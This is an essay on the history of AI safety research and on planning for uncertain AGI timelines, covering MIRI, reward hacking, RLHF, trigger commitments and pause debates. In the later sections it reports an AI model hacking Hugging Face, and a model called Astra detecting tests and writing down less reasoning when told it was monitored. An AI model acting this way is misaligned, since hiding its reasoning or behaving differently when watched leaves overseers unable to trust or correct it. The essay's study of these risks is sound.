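In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected to this plan. He thought that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete design for general AI would probably miss important things. He also expected solving safety to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so somebody else would build one first. Yudkowsky replied that "Do the right thing" was not a module that someone could add to an AI later. Another reader suggested that if Yudkowsky finished his theory just as somebody else finished a machine, they might be able to combine the two.

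AI laboratories in 2026 add much of their safety training after a model has learned most of what it knows. This is closer to adding safety as a module than Yudkowsky thought possible, though he could answer that it is why their models aren't reliably safe. Legg's worry about timing has held up better, since the laboratories have built very capable systems without waiting for a finished theory.

### MIRI's mathematics

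From 2013 MIRI concentrated on "Agent Foundations", a mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should make decisions, for instance when it is part of the world it reasons about. No particular date for general AI motivated this work. In a 2016 comment on the economics website Econlib, Yudkowsky wrote that he could not name a year for its arrival and that nobody else had good knowledge of the timing either. By his account, Enrico Fermi said that useful nuclear energy was fifty years away, then ran the first reactor two years later. If people can't predict when general AI will arrive, work on a theory that takes decades has to start without a forecast.

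MIRI began a second, more practical programme in 2017, hoping to find a new basis for AI that people could understand and control, without relying on the methods used to train neural networks. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI adopted a policy in 2018 to keep much of its research private by default.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that this programme had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or the team had carried out the plan badly. But he thought the work had gone too slowly, given how soon general AI might arrive.

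Soares was describing MIRI's 2017 programme when he wrote "largely failed", though critics sometimes apply the phrase to everything MIRI did. MIRI kept a small Agent Foundations team after 2020 but did not try to expand it. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) gave a broader and more pessimistic assessment, writing that technical research, "both at MIRI and in the larger field", had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. It had made policy and public communication its main work instead. A poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023 had found a median forecast of nine years to general AI.

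MIRI's annual spending from 2019 to 2023 ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million, so it spent about $29 million to $36 million over the five years. That money paid for several kinds of work, and outsiders can't tell how much went to the failed programme. Because MIRI kept most of the research private, they also can't judge whether another group could have rescued the programme.

An employee gave a more generous account in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), while stressing that it was a personal opinion. The employee called Agent Foundations a "slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also said that a more ambitious push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee had an obvious interest in the answer, but someone who only wanted to flatter MIRI would be unlikely to volunteer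 that the ambitious push had produced so little.

In the same discussion, a critic argued that MIRI had formed its theories when Yudkowsky expected hand-written programs to lead to general AI, and had hardly changed them for deep learning. The employee replied that the type of program had never been crucial to the argument, because any system powerful enough to do what people want would be hard to make safe, and one that nobody had written by hand would be harder still. The critic later corrected part of the story, having misremembered some old exchanges with Yudkowsky about which kind of AI Yudkowsky favoured.

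The employee's reply supports the warning better than the research programme. The warning can apply to every kind of powerful AI, but a theorem about ideal reasoners helps an engineer only if somebody can connect it to the system she is training. Nobody has publicly shown such a connection in training a leading model. People still use Agent Foundations mainly as a set of concepts for discussing what could go wrong.

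It may be too early to reach that verdict on a theory. A reader of MIRI's strategy update estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever developed their own approach to the problem, and many of those shared the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for an ether that carried light before Einstein developed a theory that didn't need one. By this argument, a planner can infer little from one failed programme and a few slow ones about what a larger and more varied group could do. But a planner who expects general AI within nine years can't count on a similar breakthrough in time.

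### A cleaning robot in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) took nearly the opposite approach to MIRI's. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and included Amodei, who had doubted MIRI's whole framework five years earlier. The paper didn't rely on a date for general AI, or even on its arrival. It pointed to three trends in existing research. More systems were learning by reinforcement, which means trying things and receiving rewards for good results. The systems and their surroundings were becoming more complex, and people were letting machines act with less supervision.

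"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer (negative side effects), or cover up a mess to earn its reward without cleaning (reward hacking). People can't check everything it throws away (scalable oversight). It might put a wet mop into an electrical socket while experimenting (safe exploration), or apply habits learned in an office to a factory, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

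Amodei and colleagues also explained why some obvious remedies fail. If designers penalise the robot for every change to the room since the start, it will try to stop other people from changing the room. They could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had stood still, but that is a bad baseline for a robot carrying a heavy box. They might also penalise influence over the world, using a standard mathematical measure called empowerment. By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million houses counts as a single bit, because the robot can only press it or not.

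Parts of this work drew on the more speculative writing that Amodei had criticised. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged an earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents" and described reward hacking as a general form of "wireheading", an older term for a machine tampering with its own source of reward. Their contribution was to state such problems in a form that researchers could test on existing systems.

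The paper's vocabulary remained in use. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the paper a landmark, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used its categories to classify possible AI accidents. The MIRI employee also listed hacking and brittle proxies (measures that stop tracking what people want) among the failures AI systems were showing by then.

The 2021 guide reported that one method, which treats the designer's reward as incomplete, could avoid side effects to some degree. But the general penalty for side effects that Amodei and colleagues hoped for has not become a standard part of training language models. A planner who credits the paper with finding the right problems early should also notice that they remained unsolved ten years later.

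### Learning from human preferences

The most widely used result of early safety research came a year later. Paul Christiano and Amodei, both by then at OpenAI, worked with Leike, Legg and others on a way to train a machine when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), they cited worries about machines whose goals differ from people's, but they also wanted to make reinforcement learning useful for more tasks. They gave no date for general AI.

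The method has three parts, which run at the same time. A program acts in a game or a simulated world and tries to earn a reward. A person watches pairs of one- or two-second clips of its behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices, and its predictions provide the first program's reward.

If *R*(A) and *R*(B) are the total rewards that the model assigns to two clips, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is

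exp(*R*(A)) / [exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B))].

With totals of 2 and 1, the chance is about 73%. The researchers also assumed that people choose at random one time in ten, which lowers the prediction to about 71%. They then adjusted the reward model until its predictions fitted the choices people had made.

Christiano and colleagues trained a program using feedback from people without technical training on fewer than 1% of its interactions. About an hour of these people's time taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, although it isn't clear how a programmer could have written a reward for one. People had to keep giving feedback during training, or the program would exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The method reduced this reward hacking but didn't remove its cause.

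Later researchers extended the method in steps, some of which *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites. In 2020, Amodei, Christiano and others used human comparisons to train a model to summarise text, and OpenAI then trained language models to follow instructions in a similar way. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained partly by this method. Companies still used human preferences to train their assistants in 2025 and 2026, but they had also begun to use other AI systems as judges and to reward answers that a computer could check.

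It took five years to get from backflips to ChatGPT, which suggests that the couple of years in Ord's business examples underestimates how long a sequence of research steps can take. The five-year gap is also evidence against his 2014 essay's proposal to postpone most specific research by a decade, because researchers who waited until 2024 to study human preferences would have started after the first products using them were released.

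Whether the method counts as successful safety work depends on what people wanted from it. It makes assistants more helpful and less likely to follow harmful requests, but it works only if people can recognise good behaviour. A person can tell a backflip from a fall, but may not be able to tell which of two long mathematical proofs contains a subtle error. Scalable oversight of machines more capable than their judges is still an unsolved problem.

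These four cases seem to favour work that researchers could test on existing systems over work on machines that nobody had built. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the successful papers were also the most recent, and their writers had seen deep learning succeed, which Yudkowsky had not when he wrote in 2001. Waiting had made the problem easier to see, as we would expect from Ord's argument about nearsightedness.

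### People, institutions and the race to build

Little of the early technical work survives in current systems, so some people think its main product was the researchers and organisations it left behind. MIRI's history gives this claim some support. From about 2006 to 2012 it put most of its effort into building communities that took the risks of advanced AI seriously, and it later helped set up shared offices for other safety groups, including Redwood Research. By 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

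Amodei and Legg are the most striking examples. Both objected to the institute's approach and later helped write safety research that the industry used. But they were already interested enough to join the argument, so their later work doesn't show that the institute got them interested.

Opponents of starting now can cite the same careers. Legg co-founded DeepMind and Amodei co-founded Anthropic, two of the organisations now racing to build general AI, and Tallinn invested early in both. In February 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to speed up general AI than anyone else, partly by interesting people in it and by helping DeepMind get funding. Altman was also teasing an opponent, so his estimate needs some caution, but he was well placed to know what had influenced OpenAI's founders.

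Technical safety work could have had the same effect. Christiano and colleagues had said that their method could greatly expand the uses of reinforcement learning, and it later helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. Revenue from those products paid for larger models. Amodei's 2011 remark about setting off the bomb applies uncomfortably well to his later work. MIRI took this danger seriously enough to keep its research private, which may have prevented some harm but also made its findings harder for others to use or correct.

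The claim about people and the counterclaim about the race can both be true. To judge their net effect, we would need to know what would have happened without the early safety researchers. Legg might have founded DeepMind anyway. Other researchers had been training programs with human ratings since at least 2009, so somebody would probably have applied the idea to deep learning within a few years, perhaps without thinking about safety. It is harder to guess whether the people who then ran the laboratories would have worried less about what they were building.

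If early safety work brought general AI forward by two years and useful safety research forward by four, it gave researchers two more years to prepare. If it instead brought AI forward by four years and the research by two, they have two years less. Both possibilities fit everything that has happened since 2001. Historians could narrow the range by asking founders and investors what they would have done without that early work, though even honest founders can only guess.

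## Plans that do not rest on one date

A planner who prepares for general AI by a single date, whether 2030 or 2050, may find in 2031 that she prepared too early or too late. She can't tell in advance which mistake she is making, so she needs a plan that keeps the harm from either one bearable.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose that a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of damage if general AI arrived within ten years. It is worth buying if the chance of arrival in that time is more than 1 in 50, or 2%, so a planner who puts the chance at 5.9% should buy it. Like most sensible precautions against unlikely events, it will probably look like a waste of money afterward, because if her estimate is right, there is a 94% chance that general AI won't arrive within the ten years.

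Warnings that look wrong can do harm because people may stop listening to later ones. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. In his Forethought essay arguing for broad timelines, Ord predicted a similar reaction in 2027. Many people had heard of the scenario *AI 2027*, and newspapers had reported it as a precise prediction, although its authors meant it as an illustration. He thinks that if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2035, the people who warned about it may have lost much of their influence. Nobody has measured this effect for AI.

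Expecting an early date can also make people abandon slow work. After publishing a book on catastrophic risks in 2020, Ord thought there was no time to write another, but he later decided this was a mistake. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so a new book would keep about 80% of its value. A ten-year project would keep more than half, since his median estimate for transformative AI is 12 years away. It would still be the better choice if it were twice as valuable as any project with an immediate effect.

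Critics also say that attention to future dangers distracts from present ones, such as biased software and fraud. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe, but they still worried more about immediate harms. This is good evidence about readers' attention but weaker evidence about budgets, since money a ministry spends on future dangers is not available for present ones.

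A false alarm may also start a race. In the late 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By September 1961 intelligence agencies thought it had 10 to 25 launchers, but the United States went on to deploy 1,000 missiles of one type alone. Ord worries that American limits on selling advanced chips to China may be a similar mistake. He writes that White House officials knew the limits would encourage China to build its own chip industry, but they were thinking about short timelines. If transformative AI comes in 2035, China will have had 13 years to catch up.

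The harm from preparing too late is harder to document, because no one has yet faced general AI unprepared. Two events in 2026 give some idea of it. An internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models. In July, 1,224 employees of the leading laboratories signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wrote that the world lacked the technical and political tools to slow AI development deliberately. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

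People who agree that regulating AI too much or too little could do harm still disagree about how large each harm would be. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Grace argued that the stakes of too much regulation are minuscule beside those of too little. She also thought a society that stopped developing AI would probably start again if the benefits were as great as people hoped. She compared people who worry that it never would to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again.

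*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a paper from the American policy research organisation RAND, sets out the other side. Bad rules can favour large companies over small ones, concentrate power in a few laboratories, and restrict the tools that defenders use. They can also discourage research, and the discoveries lost as a result can't be counted. The paper adds that the argument from unequal stakes, like Pascal's mugging, could justify almost any spending on safety. Grace's comparison to a man on fire is strongest if the danger is already present. Someone who thinks general AI is fifty years away would say that it isn't, and that precautions have drawbacks.

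### Resilience instead of emergency measures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued more fully against emergency measures in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In a June 2025 debate with Kokotajlo on the Limitless Podcast, Narayanan argued that AI was powerful but ultimately controllable.

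Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. Repairing insecure software, for example, is useful whether the attacker is an AI, a person using AI or a person working without AI. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few organisations. If everyone relies on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all, and if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, the restrictions will have increased inequality for no good reason.

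Much of this advice would also help if general AI came early, but two of its assumptions might then fail. The first is that there will be enough time to build resilience. Hospitals and power companies can take years to replace old computers. The second is that slow adoption will protect people, which is true only for systems that can't do harm until somebody adopts them. The model that hacked Hugging Face was still inside OpenAI. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better ordinary security might have stopped it. That is a good reason to start improving security immediately, but security alone might not be enough against a much more capable system.

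### Preparing as much as the project expects to succeed

In 2001 Yudkowsky advised AI projects to prepare in proportion to their own expectations. A company only making a useful product needed to do little, but one that seriously expected to surpass human intelligence should keep its safety features one step ahead of what its present AI required. It should also leave room in its designs for stronger features later.

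People who disagree about dates can all follow this advice, and it also shows when someone's plans don't match their forecast. If the head of a laboratory tells investors that general AI will arrive by 2028 but has no safety plan for 2028, either he doesn't believe his forecast or he thinks the AI will be harmless. If he thinks it will be harmless, others can ask him why. A regulator could base a company's duties on the dates in its fundraising documents, although companies would then have a reason to leave the dates out.

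Builders may succeed without expecting to. Lenat didn't expect runaway improvement from Eurisko, so advice that applies only to builders who expect it wouldn't have required him to do anything extra.

Staying one step ahead is also much easier if each new AI is only slightly more capable than the last. If an AI improved itself within hours, a safety measure that suited only the next version might be out of date before anyone could replace it. Yudkowsky therefore rejected safety measures that work only while an AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. He wrote that they might work very well at first but would fail completely in the long run. By this standard, a company can't stay one step ahead just by putting a better filter on each new model.

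Competition adds a difficulty that hardly affected the small projects of 2001. A company that expects to reach general AI soon has more reason both to prepare and to hurry. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how, when a company holds back, its rivals release better models and win over its customers, its investors and the best researchers. Laboratory heads may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still not want to go first.

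### Measures that are ready at any time

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind wrote that they were highly uncertain about timelines but found it plausible that powerful AI would exist by 2030. They wanted to be able to put safety measures in place quickly if necessary, so they concentrated on measures that fit easily into the way companies already train models. Their approach resembles an "anytime" algorithm, which can give a usable answer whenever it is stopped and a better one if it runs for longer.

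Choosing safety methods that will be ready soon has a disadvantage, because other lines of research might lead to stronger and more general guarantees. But nobody knows whether that research will be finished in time, and the less tidy methods will be ready sooner. Suppose a company learns that it has six months before its next model becomes dangerous. A monitoring program that engineers can install in two months will help, even if it misses some bad behaviour, while a theory that needs another five years of research will come too late.

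Shah and colleagues plan two lines of defence against an AI that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. The first is to train the model well, using other AI systems to help people judge work that is too difficult for them to check alone. The second, in case training fails, is to treat the model like an untrusted employee by limiting its access and monitoring what it does. The second line is useful even if nobody has worked out how to train the model well.

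The plan still makes assumptions about the future. It covers AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, but leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later. It also assumes continuity, meaning that gradual increases in computing power and research effort will not produce a large, sudden jump in ability. If this holds, researchers can test their methods on each new model and find mistakes before the next one.

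Continuity in this sense doesn't guarantee much time. Shah and colleagues think AI might speed up its own development, so that many small steps take place within a few months. Suppose researchers need three months to test their safety measures on each new generation of models. They have nine months to spare if a generation takes a year, but if it takes one month, the company will have trained three more generations by the time they finish testing the first. Shah and colleagues may therefore hand more of the safety research to AI systems, which helps only if people can trust those systems.

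Some evidence suggests that quick measures can weaken as models improve. Rodriguez reports that testers found OpenAI's Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. Astra isn't a Google model, and these results don't show that Google's testing or monitoring would fail. But both methods are important parts of the anytime approach, and a company that counted on having them ready could find them less useful when it needed them.

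The approach therefore works best alongside slower research. Once a company has something it can use, that research becomes less urgent, and the company may stop paying for it even if it intended to continue.

### Spreading effort over several dates

A group can prepare for several dates at once, which no single project can do. Ord recommends hedging, which means putting more effort into preparing for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He strongly recommends that governments, universities and charities do more of this. But he thinks people already working on AI risk may have gone too far and be betting on an early date instead of hedging against one. He isn't sure, because nobody can see everything the community is doing.

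Ord would therefore keep some people on work that takes five years or more, such as founding research fields, training students or building careers in government. When he met Allan Dafoe around 2016, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the term meant. Ten years later the field had hundreds of practitioners. This example was chosen with hindsight, and most new fields never grow that large, but a funder who supports only projects that will finish within three years gives up the chance of such growth.

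Plans for a late arrival should also depend less on present conditions. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the leading companies and the American president will probably be the same as in 2026. By 2035 there may be different leading companies, a different kind of AI and much stronger public feeling about it. Ord suggests that people preparing for that world should pay less attention to the daily news and be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in power now.

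RAND's researchers start from military planning, where planners prepare for a possible war even when they disagree about how likely it is. The researchers distinguish measures that depend on a date from measures that are useful on any timeline. Strict safety requirements that take effect immediately make sense mainly if general AI is near. Staff who can test AI systems, ways to track what those systems can do, and forums for talks between governments are useful whether general AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it uses methods nobody has invented yet.

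These measures appeal to people who disagree. Suppose a ministry can afford only one of three programmes, and its staff score how much good each would do.

| Programme | Benefit if general AI comes early | Benefit if it comes late | Expected benefit at a 5.9% chance of early arrival | At 40% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures | 60 | 0 | 3.5 | 24 | 48 |
| Slow research | 0 | 40 | 37.6 | 24 | 8 |
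| Staff who test AI systems | 30 | 25 | 25.3 | 27 | 29 |

An official who gives early arrival a 5.9% chance would choose the slow research, and one who gives it 80% would choose the emergency measures. Both would rank the testing staff second, well ahead of the other's first choice, so it is the obvious compromise if they have to agree. Funding the testing staff is also better than dividing the money equally between the other two programmes. If half the money does half the good, that division would give a benefit of 30 if general AI came early and 20 if it came late.

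The testing staff are the better choice in the example because it assumes that they could start in time. Hiring and training them might take three years. RAND's researchers acknowledge that some credible forecasters, including laboratory heads, expect general AI within one to four years, and that much of the preparation they recommend might come too late. They call this a reason for urgency.

People can also disagree about which measures are useful on any timeline. RAND's researchers write that investment in innovation should continue whatever anyone believes about dates. That is sensible if faster progress brings benefits and the dangers are manageable, but someone who thinks AI companies are close to losing control of their systems would consider it dangerous to fund faster progress. One goal of RAND's report is to maintain American leadership in AI, which a Chinese or Brazilian ministry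 wouldn't share.

Language models wrote most of the first draft of RAND's report, and RAND researchers directed, checked and revised it. The finished version repeats Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken claim that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions. The mistake matters little for RAND's planning advice, which depends only on the forecasts being uncertain.

### Promises that depend on a measurement

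A trigger commitment is a promise to take a stated safety measure once a measured capability is reached, whatever the date. A laboratory might promise to secure a model's files once the model can break into well-defended computers. Someone who expects this in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2047 can make the same promise, and the second may agree more willingly because she thinks it will require nothing of her for twenty years.

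RAND's researchers suggest two measurements that should lead planners to give up assumptions based on long timelines: an AI system completing software projects that take several weeks without help, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. They also recommend matching the measurement to the decision. Safety rules should depend on what systems have shown they can do, while policies on jobs can wait for changes in the labour market.

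These would be triggers for thinking again, but some laboratories have made the more demanding promise to act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, sets two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". The company promises to have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches "High", and during development as well if the model reaches "Critical".

In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in hacking ability for the first time. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's own account, its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and on 1 September the company named Astra its first model at the Critical level. It began a limited release two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

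The trigger clearly had some effect. Rodriguez, who doubts that companies can restrain themselves, called the pause expensive and admirable. OpenAI also acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the line. This matters because a company that waits for proof may act too late. Seven months passed between OpenAI's first High model and its first Critical one, so work on any Critical-level safeguard that took a year to build would have had to start before OpenAI reached the High level.

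But Rodriguez also reports that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. This doesn't mean the company broke its promise about hacking, because a trigger commitment protects people only from the danger that somebody thought to measure. The testers were unsure whether Astra behaved well only when it thought someone was watching, and limiting the public's access to its hacking skills does not answer that question.

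Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to make it only if it would not meaningfully increase overall risk. The company itself would decide whether a change met that condition.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 included a pledge to pause if the company's safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic dropped that pledge before anything triggered it, in a new version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic instead promised to publish plans for its safety work and reports on its models' risks.

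Anthropic's reason had some merit. If one careful company stops and the rest continue, the world may get general AI slightly later from somebody less careful. But that was just as true in 2023, when the pledge probably seemed unlikely to constrain the company much for some time. A promise about the distant future is easy to make, and the person who made it has more and more reason to change it as the time approaches. Trigger commitments are supposed to make the date irrelevant, but whether a company will keep one can depend a great deal on how soon it expects to have to act on it. A law or a contract with an outside body would make the promise harder to withdraw, as would a rule that any weakening takes effect only after a year.

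### When nobody can read the instrument

A trigger also requires somebody to notice when a system reaches the threshold. METR estimates an AI's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It could tell that one new Anthropic model had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but not how much longer the horizon was.

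RAND's suggested trigger, a project of several weeks, is well beyond this 16-hour limit. Two working weeks are 80 hours, five times as long. In June 2026 Anthropic estimated that these horizons were doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a system would take about nine months to get from 16 hours to 80, and METR's tasks could not reliably measure how close it was during that time.

A company should also set its threshold well below the level at which a system becomes dangerous. Suppose that level is a horizon of 80 hours, and the company tests its models every three months and needs another six months to install safeguards. In the worst case, a model crosses the threshold the day after a test, and the safeguards are ready about nine months later. If horizons double every four months, they will grow by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, in that time. The company must therefore set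 its threshold at about 80 / 4.8, or 17 hours, which is just beyond what METR can measure reliably.

This calculation depends on a forecast of how quickly AI will improve. A trigger commitment removes the need to predict when general AI will arrive, but someone must still predict the time between the warning and the danger. People can predict this more accurately because it covers months instead of decades and they can check their predictions against each new model. Their predictions would still fail if AI research suddenly accelerated.

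One remedy for unclear test results is for a company to promise to install safeguards unless it can show that a model is below the threshold, as OpenAI in effect did in August when it could not rule out the Critical level. This will cause more false alarms, but it also gives the company a reason to pay for better tests, since an unclear result would now cost it money.

According to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, the most advanced level any laboratory has reached, but he still prefers "pacing" AI development to pausing it. If he is right about measurement, an agreement between companies or countries to advance at a certain pace would be hard to check even with better tests, and each side could suspect the other of being further ahead than it admitted.

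A plan can also use a measurement to decide when to resume work rather than when to stop. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with Patel, Christiano put the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, unless something slowed AI development. He thinks laboratories should pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China might steal them, and the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their own systems going wrong. Outside experts could test a laboratory's security by trying to break in, which is much easier than testing whether general AI is near. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself.

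### What people still disagree about once they agree to prepare

In late November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed what to do next. Patel (2026), who published the conversation as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, was surprised by how much they agreed. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both thought the difference was not very large and that the world needed a serious plan either way. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it would eventually need China to sign a treaty.

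Kokotajlo and Erdil differ mainly over what would happen if the supply of chips stayed fixed. Better AI systems might find ways to use the same chips more efficiently and so produce even better systems. Kokotajlo thinks this process will probably speed up progress a great deal once AI research is fully automated, which he considers slightly more likely than not in 2027. Erdil accepts that it could happen, but sees too little evidence that the improvements would continue long enough to produce, say, ten years of progress in six months. His median date for full automation is 2040.

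Under the rule about the $1 million precaution, a measure is worth taking at 20% if it costs less than a fifth of the damage it would prevent in an early explosion, and at 50% if it costs less than half. Erdil and Kokotajlo should therefore agree to take cheap measures, such as protecting models from theft or drafting a treaty, and to reject any that cost more than half of the damage they would prevent. They would disagree about measures that cost between a fifth and half, which might well include an immediate pause in AI development.

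The allocation rule gives a similar result for budgets. If work on an early explosion had ten times the leverage of other safety work, it would get 71% of the effort at a probability of 20%, and 91% at 50%. It would be the main priority in both cases, and the higher probability would shift only about a fifth of the total effort.

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Patel's advertisement for the conversation suggests one reason, which is that people "still won't understand what's at stake" if a pause starts now. A pause that few people understand might collapse, and a second attempt would then be harder. But waiting for better evidence is a good plan only if the evidence comes in time to act on it. If Kokotajlo is right about 2027, people who wait until 2028 will be able to do little about the danger.

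Other disagreements about a pause have little to do with dates. Few people have predicted very powerful AI sooner than Dario Amodei of Anthropic, yet at the end of November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks people can build AI safely, that its benefits are great and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland disagreed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If China still insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

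Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he considers an international agreement probably necessary. He thinks Amodei believes a slowdown within the United States might be enough. Knowing exactly when general AI would arrive would not settle this, because people could still disagree about how long the safety work would take and whether China would sign an agreement.

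They could also disagree about whether one company should stop alone. The writer Scott Alexander argues against urging companies to stop even if their rivals continue. Mowshowitz rejects this argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, and summarises it as a choice between two plans. According to this summary, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so people should also prepare for the race to continue. If the most careful researchers leave their companies to promote a pause and the pause fails, the argument goes, the people who build general AI will be those who worried least about it.

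Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a company could pause for a limited time and resume if nobody followed. In the meantime, it could move its staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. Irving doubts that it would be easier, as some people think, to get a company to promise a pause on condition that its rivals pause too, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were going to do, and companies seldom act on such evidence. Under his plan, it would only have to wait and see whether they stopped.
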